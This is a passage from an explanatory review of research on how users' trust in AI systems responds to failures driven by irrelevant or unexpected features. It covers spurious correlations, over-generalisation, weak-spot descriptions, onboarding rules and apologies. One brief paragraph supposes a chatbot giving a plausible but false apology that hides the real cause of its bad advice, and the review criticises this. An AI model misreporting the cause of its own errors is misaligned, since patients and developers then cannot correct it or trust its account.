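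All five features in the charts were relevant to the job, so none would have violated a typical participant's folk theory of relevance. The algorithm weighted relevant features badly, which is harder to notice than using an irrelevant one. A chart showing that the CV's font had lowered the score might have had the opposite effect.

The experiment therefore supports a link between unexpected outputs and lower trust, but it does not compare irrelevant-feature failures with ordinary errors. It also does not test memory, because participants rated their trust moments after seeing each score. The classification experiment with sentences about jackets and laptops comes closer, and it gave no sign that obvious mistakes were especially memorable.

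### Use of a forbidden feature as a moral failure

When a system uses a feature that people consider wrong to use, such as race in a bail model, they may see a failure of integrity instead of competence. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains why that could damage trust more. People generally believe that a competent person can still perform badly, for example when unmotivated, but that an honest person will not act dishonestly in any situation. They therefore discount a single poor performance but treat a single dishonest act as a sign of the person's character. In the paper's example, people still consider someone who embezzled once an embezzler, even after years without another theft.

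This explanation applies the same reasoning about likelihood as the reliability explanation, but to honesty. A dishonest act is damaging because people think an honest person would almost never commit it. People discount a poor performance because a capable person may have lacked motivation. That discount may not carry over to machines, since a program can't lack motivation.

Kim and colleagues showed 200 business students a videotaped interview with an applicant for a senior accounting job. In every version, the recruiter said the applicant had been accused of understating a client's capital gains on a tax return. Some students heard that the applicant had not known the tax rules well enough, and others heard that the applicant had done it intentionally. The applicant then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

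Apologising generally worked better when the accusation concerned knowledge, and denying worked better when it concerned intent. This pattern appeared in ratings of the applicant's integrity, willingness to hire and the responsibilities students would assign, but not in ratings of competence or general willingness to take a risk on the applicant. In a second study with 444 students, the difference between the two kinds of accusation remained after an official ruling declared the applicant guilty or innocent.

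These studies show that people can respond differently to the same mistake depending on whether they attribute it to ignorance or dishonesty. But the studies tested how to repair trust, not which accusation lowers it more. In a pilot study, both accusations significantly lowered trust on every measure. Participants were also judging a person, not a machine. Lee and See warn that automation has no intentions of its own, but add that it embodies its designers' intentions. They also say that people may attribute motives to machines that seem sophisticated or can speak. Users who object to a bail model's use of race may therefore blame the company that built it.

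The moral explanation distinctively predicts that admitting the fault and promising to correct it will restore a good deal of trust when users blame incompetence, as with a model's reliance on snow, but less when the model used race, because the admission would confirm the offence. It also predicts that users will react more strongly if they learn that engineers deliberately included race than if the model picked it up from its training data.

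Another prediction is that proving that a feature is useful will not fully restore trust. The fairness ratings in the survey on predicting reoffending followed this pattern, but the survey did not measure trust.

Moral disapproval may partly explain the law students' distrust of the bail model, but it can't explain a loss of trust over snow, because nobody has a duty to ignore snow. Typos are less clear-cut. Few people would object on principle to a chatbot that reacts to spelling, but many might object if it gave worse medical advice to people with little schooling or people writing in a second language. Experiments that use typos as a harmless, irrelevant feature would therefore need to ask participants whether the failure seemed unfair.

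## When is the loss of trust justified?

Users are justified in losing trust in a system after an irrelevant-feature failure if the failure gives them good reason to expect worse results in their own cases, or if the system should not be using the feature at all. They can also lose more trust than the failure warrants. Whether the loss is justified depends largely on whether their folk theory of relevance is right.

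### When the folk theory is right

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in an archive of online discussion groups. It correctly classified 94.0% of the posts held back for testing. But explanations of its answers showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

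The researchers then collected 819 web pages on each subject to test the classifier on new data. They also trained a second version after removing many of the suspect words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-back posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Suspect words removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier did only slightly better on the web pages than guessing, which would get half of them right. A user who lost trust in it after learning that it relied on "Posting" would have been right to do so, and going by the test score would have meant choosing the worse classifier. But the original would have been better for someone who only wanted to sort more posts from the same archive, because the suspect words were useful there.

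People could improve the classifier without training in machine learning. The researchers recruited ten crowd workers, showed each of them ten posts with the ten most influential words in each, and asked which words to delete. They retrained the classifier on each worker's choices, showed each new version to five more workers, and repeated this once more, which produced 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know those pages existed. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes. When the researchers chose posts to cover as many influential words as possible, workers deleted about 200 words on average. At least half of the workers agreed on 174 of these.

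This was a favourable case for folk theories, because almost anyone can see that the word "Host" is unrelated to a writer's religion. Deleting suspect words solved only part of the problem. The researchers' own cleaned version still did much worse on web pages than on posts, and when they removed the message headers altogether, the classifier used the names of frequent posters. Finding one irrelevant feature is therefore a reason to suspect there are others, and can justify losing more trust than that feature would warrant alone.

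Irrelevant information can also mislead language models. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding a red herring to problems from a graduate economics exam lowered models' accuracy by about 13 percentage points. The drop was about 21 points excluding problems that a model usually got wrong even without the red herring. The red herring lowered accuracy most on problems that the models rated as easy, so a user could not have avoided the failures by asking the model which problems were easy.

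### When an irrelevant-looking feature is informative

Pathologists grade breast cancer by whether the tumour cells form tubes, how abnormal their nuclei look and how many are dividing, a method that goes back to 1928. The grade doesn't depend on the stroma, the supporting tissue around the tumour cells. Someone who thinks that only the cancer cells matter might distrust a program that relies on the stroma, just as they would distrust one that identifies wolves by the ground they stand on.

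They would be wrong, according to *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival* (Beck, Sangoi et al., 2011). The researchers' program measured 6,642 features in images of tumours from 248 Dutch patients and learned to predict who would survive for five years. They then tested it on 286 patients in Vancouver, more of whom were older or had more advanced disease. Patients the program rated as high risk died sooner (p = 0.001), while pathologists' grades for the Vancouver patients were not significantly associated with survival.

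Three of the program's 11 most dependable features described the stroma, and a model using only those three also predicted survival in Vancouver (p = 0.004). A model using the other eight, which described the tumour cells, did so less clearly (p = 0.02). Beck and colleagues conclude that the stromal model was the stronger predictor, but a difference between two p-values is weak evidence of that.

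Later research adds to the evidence that the stroma matters. Amgad, Hodge and colleagues (2023), in *A population-level computational histologic signature for invasive breast cancer prognosis*, built a similar program using a large American study and tested it on patients from other studies. It predicted survival better than pathologists' grades, largely because of features of the stroma and immune cells. Among the patients used to develop it, the highest-risk group died of breast cancer at 6.6 times the rate of the lowest-risk group. For a version that used only the tumour cells and standard receptor tests, the ratio was 4.0. The two versions did about equally well on a set of patients with more advanced cancers.

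A program that uses an informative feature may still not work everywhere. The Dutch program first had to tell tumour cells from stroma, and the researchers had trained this step partly on images from Vancouver. When they trained it only on Dutch images, the program's predictions of survival in Vancouver were no longer statistically significant. Hospitals prepare their slides differently, so a doctor at a third hospital would have had good reason to be cautious, even though the stroma is informative.

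The time of a blood test is an even less obvious clue to a patient's health. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, analysed the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 laboratory tests, when clinicians had ordered the test predicted three-year survival more accurately than the result did. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a 2024 review, explains that hospitals usually take routine samples early in the morning, so a sample at another time can mean that a clinician was worried about the patient.

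The time of day when a test is done could help a model identify sick patients, but only while the hospital kept to its routine. If the hospital moved its routine tests to the evening, the model might mistake healthy patients for sick ones. A user's objection to the feature would be justified only after that change.

### Accurate systems with strange failures

A system can be very reliable and still make mistakes that no person would. Dreyfuss and Raux report that Dewey, the parenting chatbot, was highly accurate overall but made some mistakes unlike a person's. The version of ChatGPT they tested solved more of their mathematics problems than the average person, who solved 67%, but did worse than people on the easy ones.

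Other tasks show a similar mismatch. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of word puzzles, models missed "loll" and "illicit" more than 98% of the time, although over 83% of people found them. Human difficulty still partly predicted which puzzles the models would fail. It was less useful in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short written answers, where agreement among human graders did not reliably predict how closely the models agreed with them.

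A strange failure should therefore reduce trust only as far as it separates good systems from bad ones. In the earlier invented example, a single irrelevant-feature failure lowered a user's confidence that a system was reliable from 90% to about 15%, because the user thought that reliable systems hardly ever fail this way. Suppose that reliable systems really fail this way in 2% of cases and unreliable ones in 4%. The odds that the system is reliable should then fall from 9 to 1 to

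9 × (0.02 / 0.04) = 4.5 to 1

This probability is about 82%. An ordinary error in the same example lowers it to 75%, so here the irrelevant-feature failure should reduce trust less than the ordinary one. It would take six irrelevant-feature failures to justify the distrust that the mistaken user reached after one. If the rates of ordinary errors stay the same, the accuracy the user should expect falls only from about 92% to 91%.

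The true rates are hard to find out, but some evidence suggests that good and bad systems can be similarly sensitive. *Brittlebench* found that the leading commercial models lost about as many points as weaker ones when prompts changed. If that holds for the kind of failure a user has just seen, the user can learn little from it about whether the system is good or bad.

A strange failure can be a much stronger reason to lose trust in a model if that trust was based on exams designed for people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such exams are valid for a model only if it misunderstands things in the same ways people do. Otherwise, it can answer the questions correctly without understanding the concept behind them. Someone who trusts a chatbot because it passed a medical exam therefore has good reason to reconsider after it makes a mistake no doctor would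 make. Someone who has checked hundreds of its answers to questions like their own has much less reason to, because those answers are direct evidence of how well it handles such questions.

### Predictive features that a system should not use

Lost trust can be justified even when a feature makes a system more accurate. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to find out why machine-learning researchers call a correlation "spurious", the usual term for one that a model should not rely on. In statistics, the word means that neither thing causes the other, but only 4% of the papers relied on causation. Most gave one or more of four other reasons:

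- The correlation will not hold in new data (44%).
- It is irrelevant to the task (36%).
- Using it causes harm (28%).
- A person would not use it (18%).

The reasons for judging whether a feature should matter can conflict. Bell and Wang give the example of filters that detect abusive posts. Minorities receive a lot of abuse online, so a word such as "gay" or "lesbian" helps predict that a post is abusive. The correlation is stable, but a filter that relies on it will also remove innocent posts by or about these minorities.

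Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts mention a minority group, and 60 of these are abusive. Of the other 900 posts, 90 are abusive. A filter that removes nothing makes 150 mistakes, so it is 85% accurate. A filter that removes every post mentioning the minority makes 130 mistakes, so it is 87% accurate, but 40 of those mistakes are removals of innocent posts. People in that group have good reason to trust the second filter less, even though it is more accurate overall.

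In this example, one group of users both has the moral objection and expects bad results. A person can have the objection without that expectation, like a law student who opposes a bail model's use of race but expects its predictions to be accurate.

High accuracy can also reflect the wrong goal. Amazon's experimental hiring tool ranked women's résumés lower because it had learned from résumés that came mostly from men. If the company had judged the tool by how well it matched past hiring, it might have counted this bias as a success. *Why Should I Trust You?* gives a less serious example of a program that recommends articles. Favouring clickbait may help the program predict what people will read, but a publisher may still reject this approach because clickbait can drive readers away in the long run.

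Not every use of a sensitive feature is harmful. In a popular collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of people with blond hair are women, so programs trained on it to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as a clue. Bell and Wang think this is unlikely to cause much harm, although researchers often call the correlation spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute.

### How far to generalise from one answer

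After one failure, a user also has to decide which other tasks to stop trusting the system with. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people make this decision. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments about questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and moral reasoning.

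For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. To find pairs where they would, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict these changes. It predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a wrong answer to a simple question about colour would probably change people's expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a right answer probably would not.

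Users' generalisations about what a model can do can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user might correctly limit the first model to arithmetic but trust the second, which can also do arithmetic, with all three subjects. If each subject has 100 questions, the first model answers all 100 of the questions it is given correctly, while the second answers 200 out of 300 correctly.

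The researchers then compared people's expectations with the results of eight real models, using BERT to estimate the expectations. Let b be a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The score for each question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where α is the weight given to wrong answers. Someone who uses a model only when at least 50% sure that it is right has an α of 1, while someone who insists on 99% has an α of 99. The researchers rescaled the average scores to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for four of the models.

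| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the highest score of all eight models when mistakes were penalized lightly and the lowest when they were penalized very heavily. The researchers think larger models create false confidence, because people see them answer one question well and expect too much of them on others. Llama-2, for instance, correctly tracked the positions of players in a football puzzle but failed an almost identical one.

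The result for the highest stakes, where wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, is weaker than it sounds. The score there mostly measures how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. The figures imply that people gave both GPT-4 and the much smaller Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions the models got wrong. The two models differ by only one or two percentage points, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the difference may be due to chance. GPT-4 still had the highest score when users needed to be 90% sure.

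Later work has explained some of these patterns and qualified others. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people often leave their estimates unchanged because they generalise only between abilities they think are related, such as mathematics and physics but not mathematics and literature. Their participants drew stronger conclusions from mistakes on easy tasks than from mistakes on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues, who showed people ten attempts instead of one, found no reliable difference of that kind in what people would pay for a diagram tool. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* treats the problem as one of discovery, in which a system's usefulness depends both on its average quality and on whether users can find the areas where it is reliable.

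This research suggests that a strange failure can sometimes correct excessive trust. A user who expected the second model to handle all calculus would be right to trust it less after watching it fail at single-variable calculus. It would be a mistake, though, to stop using it for arithmetic as well.

### A test for justified distrust

A user or auditor who finds that a system relies on an unexpected feature can ask four questions:

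1. Will the feature's link to the right answer hold in the conditions of use?
2. How often does the feature occur there?
3. What does a failure cost?
4. Is it permissible to use the feature?

The test leaves out two of the reasons researchers give for calling a correlation spurious, that it is irrelevant or that a person would not use it. By the standards of traditional grading, the stroma around a tumour would count as spurious for both reasons, yet it helps predict survival. Surprise at a feature is a good reason to apply the test, but it does not show whether the feature passes.

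The first question can only be answered for a specific setting, because no correlation holds under all possible conditions. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely say which conditions they mean. An auditor can collect cases from the place where people will use the system, as the researchers did with web pages about religion, and measure how much the system's answers depend on the feature in those cases.

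The first three questions together give the expected cost of relying on the feature:

expected cost = number of cases × share with the feature × extra failures per affected case × cost per failure

Suppose a medical chatbot answers 1,000 messages, 200 of which contain typos, and the typos cause four extra pieces of bad advice per 100 affected messages. That makes eight extra failures. This could be a serious problem if eight patients wrongly stay at home, but eight poor film recommendations would hardly matter.

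Losing trust in a chatbot can also be justified for one user but not for another. Someone whose every message contains typos would face 40 extra failures per 1,000 messages, while someone who types perfectly would face none. For this reason, Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that reliability claims should specify both the users and the conditions of use, and that a benchmark score is no substitute for doing so.

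The table applies the test to some of the earlier examples.

| Feature and setting | Does the link hold? | How often does it occur? | What could a failure cost? | Is it permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, where wolves and huskies are equally likely to stand on it | No | In many photographs | A wrong label | Yes |
| Stroma, at a new hospital | Probably, if the program can recognise it there | In almost every tumour sample | The wrong treatment | Yes |
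| Time of a blood test, after the hospital changes its routine | Probably not | In every test | A missed warning | Yes |
| Words for a minority, in an abuse filter | Yes | In posts about that group | An innocent person silenced | No |

The fourth question is separate from the calculation, and its answer depends on both the feature and the decision. A program can reasonably consider a patient's sex when it estimates the risk of breast cancer, but not an applicant's sex when it ranks résumés.

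## How can users be told what a model is sensitive to?

Developers can tell users what a model is sensitive to by explaining why it makes mistakes, naming the kinds of cases it handles badly, teaching rules for when to rely on it, or showing how its answer changes when one feature changes. In trials, this information improved decisions on some tasks and made no difference on others. A plausible explanation can also lead users to trust a system more than they should.

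### Warnings about why a system errs

A single sentence explaining why a system might err can be enough to protect trust when it does. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reported three studies in which university students looked at slides of the land around Fort Sill, an American army base, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also judged the slides. The students first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After watching it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanations, one explanation the students read was that the aid can make mistakes because the shading from a tree can take a human-like form.

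This explanation makes a false alarm look like an ordinary error. Without it, a student who sees the aid report a soldier in an empty wood might conclude that the aid is broken. But people also mistake shadows for figures, and if even a good aid makes this mistake, each false alarm is weaker evidence that the aid is bad.

However, the sentence about shading leaves out how often shading misleads the aid, so students can't use it to tell a good aid from a bad one. Dzindolet and colleagues found that knowing why the aid might err increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted. A company with a poor product could exploit this by offering a plausible reason for every failure.

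The same approach might not work when the cause of an error seems strange. Most people would accept that shadows make soldiers hard to find. But if the students had read that the aid responded to the date printed on a slide, they might have trusted it less than if they had been given no explanation.

### Descriptions of weak spots

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested notices that include how often an AI fails. These "behaviour descriptions" state how an AI performs on a particular group of cases, for example that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. They don't explain why the AI performs that way.

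The researchers recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, a second saw an AI's answers, and a third saw those answers plus a description whenever a case was one of two types that the AI handled badly. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases of one weak type and one of five of the other.

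| Task | Where the AI did badly | Accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No clear difference |
| Birds | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | Higher |

These results combine the effect of the AI with the effect of the descriptions. The two groups that saw the AI's answers, with and without descriptions, did not differ significantly in overall accuracy on any task. The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers identified these birds less accurately than people who worked alone, but people who also saw the descriptions did not have this disadvantage.

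Descriptions did not help with the reviews that the AI usually got wrong. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the AI was unreliable there but not whether to overrule it. The descriptions gave participants the AI's accuracy but did not explain how to use it. Because a review is either genuine or fake, reversing every answer from an AI that is right 20% of the time would make a person right 80% of the time, compared with about 56% for people working alone. On satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate and could correct the AI's mistakes without help.

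The researchers also think that descriptions led people to rely more on the AI in cases that had no description, because people could see where its problems were. The evidence for this is weak, since they report no significant difference in accuracy on those cases between people who saw descriptions and people who saw only the AI's answers. If the effect is real, a notice that lists some of a system's weaknesses may lead users to assume that everything else is safe.

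Descriptions did not significantly change how much participants trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. Telling people that an AI does badly on reviews with several exclamation marks therefore does not necessarily put them off using it. But with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest loss of trust.

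### Rules learned from users' mistakes

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built IntegrAI, an algorithm that finds and describes a system's weak spots, and used the results to teach people. It looks for cases where people misjudge the AI, which are not always the cases where the AI performs worst.

1. **Record people's habits.** Participants do the task alone and then with the AI. The researchers note whether the person was right alone, whether the AI was right, and whether the person relied on it.
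2. **Place similar cases together.** A separate model turns each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases have similar lists. For images, the researchers used a model called CLIP, which gives a photograph and a sentence describing it similar lists.
3. **Find a region.** The algorithm searches for a neighbourhood of similar cases in which one rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent many of the mistakes that people's habits cause. The region must not be too small or too large, and the researchers can require the rule to be the right choice for most cases in it.
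4. **Repeat.** The algorithm adds further regions one at a time, and counts only the improvement that the earlier rules have not already achieved.
5. **Describe each region in words.** A language model reads captions of 15 cases inside the region and five outside it, and writes a description that separates them. The algorithm then finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst. It gives both to the language model, which writes a better description.
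6. **Teach the rules.** Users try an example from each region, find out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the rule.

Let e be the embedding of a case together with the AI's answer. The case belongs to a region if

‖w ∘ (e − c)‖ < γ

where c is the centre of the region, γ is its radius, and w sets how much each number in the list counts towards the distance. The symbol ∘ means that the lists are multiplied entry by entry. The value of a rule is its gain, added up over the cases in the region:

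gain = sum of (loss from people's habit − loss from following the rule)

The loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Suppose a region contains 20 photographs of animals on snow. Users of the wolf program usually accept its labels there and make eight mistakes, but they would make only two if they ignored it. The rule "ignore the program when there is snow" therefore has a gain of 8 − 2 = 6. If users already ignored the program on snow, the gain would be zero, however bad the program was, and the algorithm would instead teach them something they did not know.

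The fifth step matters because the first description can leave out an important detail. One region contained night-time pictures of highways without cars, but the first description did not mention cars because captions mention them only when they are present. A counterexample showing a busy city street led the language model to add that the highway was uncongested. In the researchers' earlier work, participants had to describe the regions themselves. Only half did so accurately, and those who did made significantly better decisions.

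Mozannar and colleagues first tested the lessons on blurred photographs taken from cars. Participants had to say whether each one showed a traffic light, with help from an AI that was 79.0% accurate on its own. The researchers used data from 25 people to find ten regions, then recruited four groups of 50 for the experiment.

| What participants received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.5% |
| The AI's answers | 77.2% |
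| The AI's answers after lessons | 82.6% |
| The AI's answers after simpler lessons, with regions from another method | 80.4% |
| The AI's answers with live recommendations to use or ignore them | 81.4% |
| The AI's answers after lessons, with live recommendations | 79.9% |

The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with the AI's answers alone (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). No other method produced a statistically significant improvement. Mozannar and colleagues infer that IntegrAI's lessons did more than give people practice, because the simpler lessons had a weaker result. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so practice may explain much of the gain.

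Everyone in the experiment, including those who had no lessons, also read a card listing the AI's accuracy on different groups of photographs. Users can act on such a description only if they can recognise the group before they know the answer, so some of the groups were useless for the task. The AI was 90% accurate on photographs with more than five traffic lights and 62% accurate on those with one to four, but a person trying to find out whether a photograph contains a traffic light can't place it in either group without already knowing that it does.

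In a second test, people answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with help from GPT-3.5. People alone got 52.8% right and GPT-3.5 alone got 72.9%. Together they got 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% after lessons, so the lessons made no difference. With live recommendations but no lessons, accuracy fell to 69.8%, though the drop could be chance (p = 0.10 after correction). The researchers point out that GPT-3.5's one-sentence explanations often expressed uncertainty, so users could already see when to be careful. Users also had little to add on subjects where GPT-3.5 was much more accurate than they were, and they would have even less to add to the leading models of late 2026.

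Users can learn from rules of this kind where a system does well or badly, but not which feature is responsible. An AI that misses traffic lights on highways at night might be sensitive to darkness, distance or motion blur.

### Paired examples

A developer can show that a feature is responsible by presenting two inputs that differ only in that feature, with the system's answer to each. For the wolf program, the first picture could show a husky on grass, labelled "husky", and the second the same husky on snow, labelled "wolf". Developers already produce such pairs when they look for faults. Cabrera and colleagues describe metamorphic testing, in which a developer changes an input and checks whether the output changes as it should.

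With a pair, users don't have to think of the right feature themselves, which was the step people found hardest in the feed-ranking experiment. In Popowski and colleagues' terms, the pair makes the feature available, but users may still struggle to predict a system that combines several features.

A single pair shows that a feature can change the answer, but not how often it does. In the test with patients' messages, typos changed the advice on managing a problem at home in about seven more cases per 100 than rerunning the original messages did. If users saw only one pair, typos would seem to change the advice always or never, depending on the pair. A more accurate display would draw 100 pairs at random and show how many answers changed, beside the number that changed when the developer ran the same message twice. It would also mark which answers were right, because users don't need to worry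 about a change from bad advice to good.

Pairs can also show what a system ignores. After users see a system label a husky as a wolf because of snow, they may suspect that other features affect its labels too. Pairs in which the husky gains a collar and keeps its label would show that the collar doesn't. Such pairs might therefore limit how far distrust spreads, but only for features that somebody has tested.

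The husky pair could raise or lower users' trust, because it makes the program's mistakes easier to predict but also exposes how the program reaches its answers.

### A notice for the wolf program

Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be actionable, simple and significant. Users should know from a description whether to overrule the system and what to answer instead. The description should be simple enough to remember, because too much detail can make errors harder to spot. Developers should describe only common or serious problems, because people who see constant alerts start to ignore them.

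Suppose the wolf program relies entirely on snow, and a fresh test in the valley where developers trained it gives the same counts as the 100 invented photographs described earlier. A poor notice might read:

> This program may make mistakes. Image conditions can affect results. Please check important answers.

The notice is true of almost any image program. It doesn't mention snow, and someone who followed its advice would have to check everything. A good notice gives the feature, its effect, its frequency and what to do:

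> This program labels any animal on snow a wolf and any other animal a husky, whatever the animal looks like. In a test of 100 photographs from this valley, it mislabelled three huskies on snow and two wolves on bare ground. In this valley, the label is worth keeping unless you can clearly identify the animal yourself. The program is unsuitable for places where huskies often stand on snow.

The instruction to keep the label makes sense despite that admission. On those 100 photographs, a user who overruled the program whenever the muzzle pointed the other way would correct five mistakes and introduce 16. Developers therefore need to test the advice in a notice as well as the program. Telling people to go by the animal sounds sensible but would do harm here.

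Users of a language model can often remove the feature it is sensitive to from their input. A medical chatbot's notice could say that spelling mistakes sometimes change its advice about whether to stay at home, and suggest running a spell check before sending a message. That is easier than judging whether the advice is right, which most patients can't do.

### Presenting the system as a machine

A developer can also change what users assume before they see any failure. In the delegation experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, described earlier, the AI was the better choice only for hard mathematics problems. One version of the AI was called Morgan and had a human-like logo. Presenting the AI as a "black box" instead cut the share of people who chose it for everything by more than half, and more people made the best choice.

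The drop in over-reliance is better supported because it also appeared in an earlier round with 309 people. In that round, the number who made the best choice did not increase. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems people found hard. In the second round, they told participants which set of problems was at "grade school" level and which was at "high school" level, and the increase appeared. A neutral presentation may therefore help people choose well only when they also know what humans find difficult.

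The black box gave users no information about what the AI was sensitive to, but it seems to have worked by making them assume less. By the end, people's expectations of the black box on easy problems were unrelated to their expectations on hard ones, whereas people who expected more of Morgan on easy problems tended to expect more on hard ones too.

People also expected less of the black box from the start. The difference in over-reliance remained after the researchers adjusted for this. However, they had chosen the success rates to make over-reliance likely, so lower expectations could only help. If an AI did better than people on both kinds of problem, a plain presentation might lead people to use it too little.

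### Explanations and apologies after a failure

Chatbots often apologise and explain themselves after a mistake, and Dreyfuss and Raux list both abilities among the traits that lead people to treat machines like humans. An apology might therefore make users more forgiving of one failure while encouraging them to expect human-like performance on the next task.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) studied which apologies people prefer from language-model chatbots. They showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a user called Alice pointed it out. Participants then chose between two apologies. Some apologies were a bare "I'm sorry", some explained the cause of the mistake, and some expressed empathy for its effect on Alice. Every apology came with the same correction.

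| The chatbot's mistake | Cause given in the explanatory apology | Preferred apology |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the wrong time for a reservation | It had overlooked a time zone | Explanatory |
| Suggested nursing or teaching when Alice said she liked solving problems and working in teams | Stereotypes in its training data | Empathic |
| Invented a reference | It writes from patterns without checking them | No clear preference |

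People liked explanations overall, and about half of those who chose one said they wanted to know the reason. But after the gender-biased advice, the explanation did not do significantly better than "I'm sorry" alone (p = 0.33). Some participants read it as an excuse or an attempt to blame the training data. This fits the experiments on job applicants described earlier, in which an apology helped less when people blamed dishonesty than when they blamed ignorance.

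Ashktorab and colleagues did not measure trust before and after the apologies, so participants' preferences among them don't show whether an apology restored trust. The researchers did ask, for each mistake, whether participants would trust a chatbot that made it to be right next time. Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot after the mix-up over the time than after the biased advice or the invented reference.

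Comparing the time mix-up with the biased advice is similar to the comparison the central hypothesis needs, because many people would want career advice to ignore gender. But the two mistakes also differed in subject, seriousness and whether they were morally offensive. The invented reference involved no irrelevant feature, yet participants' willingness to trust the chatbot after it did not differ significantly from their willingness after the biased advice. Participants also only imagined the mistakes, and their anger and reluctance to use the chatbot again did not differ reliably between the three cases.

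The explanation that best restores trust may depend on how the system presents itself. Ashktorab and colleagues cite research by Kim and Song in which human-like agents restored more trust by blaming themselves, while machine-like agents restored more by blaming their circumstances. These findings show which explanations people will accept, whether or not they are true. If a chatbot gives bad advice because of a typo in a patient's message, it could apologise for misunderstanding the symptoms, and neither the patient nor the developer would learn about the typo. A safer explanation would come from a test in which the product corrects the spelling, runs the message again and shows the patient both answers.

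### When disclosure costs deserved trust

If developers disclose a sensitivity that is strange but does little harm, users may abandon a system that serves them well. Developers can offer a more reassuring explanation instead, but they can also use this method to hide a harmful sensitivity.

The cost of disclosure depends on what users do instead. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right, while the websites that its users would otherwise consult would get 850 right. A notice about typos drives away one user in ten. Those users take 100 questions elsewhere and receive ten more wrong answers than they would have from the chatbot. The result for everyone depends on how many of the chatbot's 50 mistakes come from typos:

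- If typos cause two mistakes, the notice can save the remaining users from about two wrong answers at most, so it leads to about eight more wrong answers overall.
- If typos cause 40 mistakes and the notice helps the remaining users avoid half of theirs, it prevents 18, so it leads to about eight fewer wrong answers overall.

This supports telling users about serious sensitivities and leaving trivial ones to the technical documentation, where auditors can find them. It is a poor reason to disclose nothing, because developers have a financial interest in judging their own system's sensitivities trivial. Users who find out later may also feel deceived, as one Facebook user did after learning about the hidden filter.

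There is stronger experimental evidence for the opposite danger, that explanations make people trust a model too much. Misleading explanations made law students far more willing to trust the bail model, and charts of relevant features kept people closer to the recruitment algorithm's wrong scores. At Fort Sill, even a true explanation led people to trust the aid more than was warranted. By contrast, Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions of an AI's weak spots did not measurably lower trust. But those weak spots, which included short reviews and similar-looking birds, were not very strange, and the senseless boxes in the experiment with cats and dogs did lower people's expectations.

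A notice can limit the trust lost through disclosure by stating how often the failure occurs, alongside the overall accuracy of the system and of the alternative. "Typos change two answers in 1,000" sounds much less alarming than "typos can change the medical advice you receive", though both may be true. Giving the frequency isn't enough when using the feature is itself wrong. A lender that uses gender should disclose this even if few applicants are affected.

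### Changing the model instead

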